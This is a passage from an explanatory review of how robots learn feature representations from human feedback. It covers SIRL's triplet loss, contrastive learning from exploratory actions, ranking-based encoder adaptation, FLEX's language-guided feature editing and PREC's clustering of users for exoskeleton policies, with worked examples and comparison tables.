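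A neural network turns each path $\xi$ into a short list of numbers, $\phi(\xi)$. The distance between two paths is $d(\xi_1, \xi_2) = \lVert \phi(\xi_1) - \phi(\xi_2) \rVert^2$. If the person pairs $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ and leaves out $\xi_3$, the triplet loss is

$$\max\big[d(\xi_1,\xi_2) - d(\xi_1,\xi_3) + \alpha,\, 0\big] + \max\big[d(\xi_2,\xi_1) - d(\xi_2,\xi_3) + \alpha,\, 0\big]$$

where $\alpha$ is a margin. Suppose the network represents each path by a single number, the three paths start at 0, 2 and 1, and the margin is 1. The paired paths are then a distance of 4 apart, and each is a distance of 1 from the third path, so the loss is 4 + 4 = 8. If training moves the paths to 0, 0.5 and 2, the paired paths are 0.25 apart and the third is at least 2.25 from either, so the loss is zero. Training therefore pulls the paired paths together and pushes the third away.

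The researchers first tested this with simulated people in two settings:

- In a small grid, 19 numbers described each path. The four true features were the distances to a laptop and two obstacles, and the angle at which the robot held a cup.
- For a simulated arm, each path had 21 steps with 97 numbers each, or 2,037 in total. The true features were distance from the table, distance from the laptop, distance from a person, and whether the arm held things upright.

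The simulated people paired the two paths whose true features were closest. The alternatives were an untrained network, a network that learned to compress and reconstruct paths, and networks that had learned from the preferences of one, 10 or 50 simulated people. Every method that learned from people received the same number of answers.

The researchers measured how well a linear map could recover the four features from each representation, a measure similar to the alignment score described earlier. They also used each representation to learn 20 new sets of preferences and tested whether the robot could predict which of two paths a person would prefer. With 1,000 similarity answers, SIRL did best on both measures in both settings. With only 100 answers, it had no advantage in predicting preferences in the arm setting.

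The untrained network often beat the networks trained on preferences. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the trained networks had learned features that happened to fit the earlier preferences but didn't matter in themselves. A representation learned from other people's preferences can therefore work less well for a new owner than an untrained one.

### From simulated people to real ones

Ten people then each answered 100 similarity questions about the simulated arm, with only the table and laptop features. Each person also received a scenario, such as smoke in the kitchen, which meant the arm should stay high above the table, and answered 100 questions about which of two paths suited that scenario. The researchers trained one representation on all 1,000 similarity answers and compared it with the untrained network, which had been the best realistic alternative in simulation.

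The shared representation was twice as good at recovering the two features (p < 0.0001). It also predicted people's preferences significantly better (p = 0.025), even when the researchers left out the similarity answers of the person they were testing (p = 0.043). But the improvement was much smaller than in simulation.

Bobu and colleagues give several reasons. The screen showed three-dimensional paths in two dimensions, and some participants judged similarity differently depending on the viewpoint. Others struggled to judge similarity when one pair of paths matched in height and another pair matched in distance from the laptop. The simulated people had a fixed rule for such cases, but real people have to decide which feature matters more. An owner who worries about the laptop will probably judge by distance from it, so similarity answers may reveal preferences after all. People's answers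 about preferences were also noisy.

The test with left-out answers shows that a representation can carry over to a new person, but the researchers had described the same two features to everyone. The new person differed from the others mainly in their assigned preference. A real housemate might care about something the others had never considered, such as the noise the arm makes.

In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) let people decide what mattered. They asked 25 people to design signals for Kuri, a small wheeled robot that helps find lost items. The signals had to show, for example, that the robot was searching or that it had found something but needed help. People browsed up to 100 videos, sounds or head movements at a time and tried out the ones that interested them.

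The researchers used these choices as training data, so nobody had to answer extra questions. Their method assumes that any two options a person tried are alike, and that any two they ignored are alike. If someone sees four sounds and tries two, the method can form four triplets and use them in the same kind of loss as SIRL. The assumption is crude, since people can ignore two sounds for unrelated reasons, but pooling many people's choices should reduce the resulting errors.

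A new group of 42 people then ranked robot behaviours. The first group's features captured more of what people preferred than self-supervised features, which a network learns from the behaviours without human input. The first group's features also needed fewer answers, used fewer dimensions and had properties that should make them easier to explain. This is better evidence than SIRL's that features carry over between people, at least for robot signals, where tastes vary widely and no signal makes the robot fail at its job.

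### A representation based on one person's preferences

A robot can also judge how alike two behaviours are by how much the person likes each one. In *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, a person ranks three videos of a robot. The method treats the best video as more similar to the second-best than to the worst, and uses such comparisons to adjust a pretrained vision encoder, a network that turns camera images into lists of numbers. The robot can then score its own behaviour by how closely it matches a preferred video in the adjusted representation.

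The researchers report that this reduced the human feedback needed by a factor of five. They say collecting 200 rankings for a single task takes about a day. From 20 rankings by real people, they generated many more artificial ones and used them to adjust existing policies for three tasks on a real robot arm. In one task, a robot that tended to squeeze a bag of chips in the middle learned to pick it up by the edges.

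The representation also carried over to other robot bodies. *What Matters to You?* (2023), the first version of this work, used rankings of videos of one simulated robot to train another with a different shape. The second robot succeeded about as often as one trained on the true reward, while robots trained with competing visual rewards rarely succeeded.

However, a representation like this might not suit a new owner. If one owner finds squeezing the bag and dropping it equally bad, the robot learns to treat the two as alike, but a housemate might object only to dropping it. In SIRL's simulated tests, representations learned from preferences had this kind of problem, although the tests used path coordinates instead of images. The transfer tests in *What Matters to You?* changed the robot but not the preference.

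### When the objects change

*FLEX*, the system from *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* that edits a robot's features when its owner complains, also has to cope with new objects. In October 2026 its developers reported tests in which a simulated arm had to carry coffee without endangering any electronics. The objects changed over five stages, and the robot kept its features from one stage to the next:

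1. There is only a wooden bowl on the table. The person wrongly thinks it matters and tells the robot to go near it, so the robot adds a bowl feature.
2. A laptop appears, the person complains, and the robot adds a laptop feature.
3. The bowl and the laptop overlap, so the bowl feature pulls the coffee towards the laptop. The person tells the robot to ignore the bowl, and it removes the feature.
4. A phone overlaps the laptop. The robot avoids both, although it has no phone feature, so the person has nothing to correct.
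5. The laptop is gone, and the robot would now carry the coffee over the phone. The person complains, and the robot broadens its laptop feature to cover all electronics.

An advantage of representing features explicitly is that someone could read the robot's list of features and notice that it included only the laptop. Watching the robot in the fourth stage would not reveal the problem.

The researchers tested the features learned at each stage on all five stages. They used similar sequences for a lit candle near paper products and a bowling ball near fragile dishes. FLEX learned the right reward after one or two corrections and kept doing well. Three alternatives got worse as corrections accumulated: one that could only add features, one that started with a long list and removed the irrelevant ones, and one that let the language model freely rewrite the whole list. All four used the same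 language model, GPT-4o, so the model's general knowledge can't explain the difference.

The results were similar when the researchers combined the 12 participants' typed corrections with expert demonstrations on a physical arm. They did this after the study, so no participant corrected a real robot while it was moving.

The method depends on each object having written labels, such as "metal" and "electronic", which the language model chooses from when it broadens a feature. A home robot would have to produce these labels from camera images. In 105 separate trials of each type of edit, the language model made the wrong decision about adding a feature 8.6% of the time, about broadening one 5.7% and about removing one 3.8%. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would lead to at least one wrong decision.

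A related method, *GIFT* (2026), aims to infer such broader intentions from demonstrations, so that people don't have to reteach a robot in every new setting.

### One representation for a whole population

A company with thousands of customers may not be able to offer each one a separately trained robot. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of powered exoskeletons, which US regulators treat as medical devices when they are for medical use. The manufacturer has to validate the software, and validating a separate policy for every user would be a large burden. A single policy for everyone would be easier to validate but could neglect people with unusual preferences. Kim and colleagues therefore train a small number of policies, each for a group of similar people.

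Their method, published in July 2026, first trains one encoder on recorded movements pooled from all users. The encoder learns to predict how each action will change the state, without using anyone's preferences. The researchers then freeze the encoder and train a separate reward decoder for each group to turn the encoder's output into a reward. They train these decoders on short recordings that each user has labeled good or bad.

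Nobody knows the groups in advance, so the method alternates between assigning users to groups and retraining the decoders. Suppose a user has labelled three recordings. Group A's decoder gives those labels probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, which multiply to 0.504, and group B's gives 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.12. If the groups start out equally likely, the probability that the user belongs to group A is 0.504 / 0.624, or about 81%, so the method assigns them to A. Their labels then count fully towards training A's decoder. They also count slightly towards training B's, which keeps a decoder from overfitting when its group is small.

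This resembles the earlier method that sorted workers into "safe" and "efficient" types, but that method formed its groups before learning any rewards. Here, a group's decoder can help place a user whose few labels would be hard to interpret alone.

Kim and colleagues tested the method, PREC, on four simulated walking bodies, each with 30 artificial users who labelled 50 or 100 recordings. The users scored each recording on three qualities, such as posture and energy use, and differed in how they weighted them. When the researchers sorted users into five groups, PREC scored 0.54 on a standard measure of how well separated the groups are, where 1 is the maximum. The best alternative scored 0.27, even though it had direct access to the three qualities. With two groups, the scores were almost the same (0.64 and 0.62).

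The researchers then trained a policy for each group and measured how well it suited the users. With three or five groups, PREC suited users better than a single shared policy or separate reward models for each person, both on average and for the worst-off 30%. It generally kept its advantage when the researchers introduced errors into 16% or 28% of the labels.

To measure the contribution of the shared encoder, they replaced it with an ordinary network. Users' average satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell for all four bodies:

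| Simulated body | With the shared encoder | With an ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.798 | 0.784 |
| Ant | 0.468 | 0.417 |
| Hopper | 0.766 | 0.643 |
| Walker2d | 0.577 | 0.512 |

So a shared representation can help a robot learn from limited feedback even when people's preferences differ. But these users differed only in how they weighted the same three qualities, and the researchers measured satisfaction only for the 30 users who had supplied the labels. A newcomer could label a few recordings and join the group whose decoder best fit those labels, but the study didn't test this.

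The encoder might also be a poor fit for the mug example. It learns whatever helps predict movement, and a laptop under the arm's path doesn't affect how the arm moves. Training would therefore do little to preserve the laptop's position, which is what the owner cares about. Posture and gait, by contrast, are closely tied to movement.

### What was new in each test

The studies differ so much in what they changed that their scores can't be compared directly.

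| Method | Held constant | New at test | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature traces | Arm and true reward | Arm positions; start and end points; the laptop's position in one feature test | 12 people taught features in simulation; an expert did the rest |
| SIRL, simulated tests | Environment and four true features | Preferences | None |
| SIRL, user study | Environment and two described features | Preferences; also the person in one test | 10 people |
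| Exploratory actions | The job of choosing robot signals | People, who now ranked behaviours instead of browsing | 25 people for training, 42 for testing |
| *What Matters to You?* | Task and preference | Robot body | None reported for this test; real rankings in the later work on a physical arm |
| FLEX | Preference within each sequence | Objects and their positions; start and end points | 12 people typed corrections |
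| PREC | Users, bodies and three qualities | New runs by the trained policies | None |

None of these tests combines a new person with new objects, although a robot that moves to another home would face both at once.

These studies also leave open how much teaching a large pretrained encoder would need. The FLEX study's comparison with GPT-4o is fair in this respect because every method had the same language model. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* compares ways of adapting visual representations, so it comes closest to a fair comparison for camera images. The baselines for feature traces and SIRL were small networks that worked from coordinates, and PREC's encoder learned only from recordings of the simulated bodies. The exploratory-action features beat self-supervised ones, but that doesn't show they would beat a large model trained on web images.

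A large pretrained encoder may already distinguish laptops from other objects and need only a few demonstrations to learn that a laptop matters. It could also pick up on the camera angle, as the policies that Xing and colleagues tested did. A fair test would compare demonstrations with feature teaching, using the same encoder and the same amount of a person's time for each. Researchers could then move the robot to another owner's desk and see which version needed less correction.
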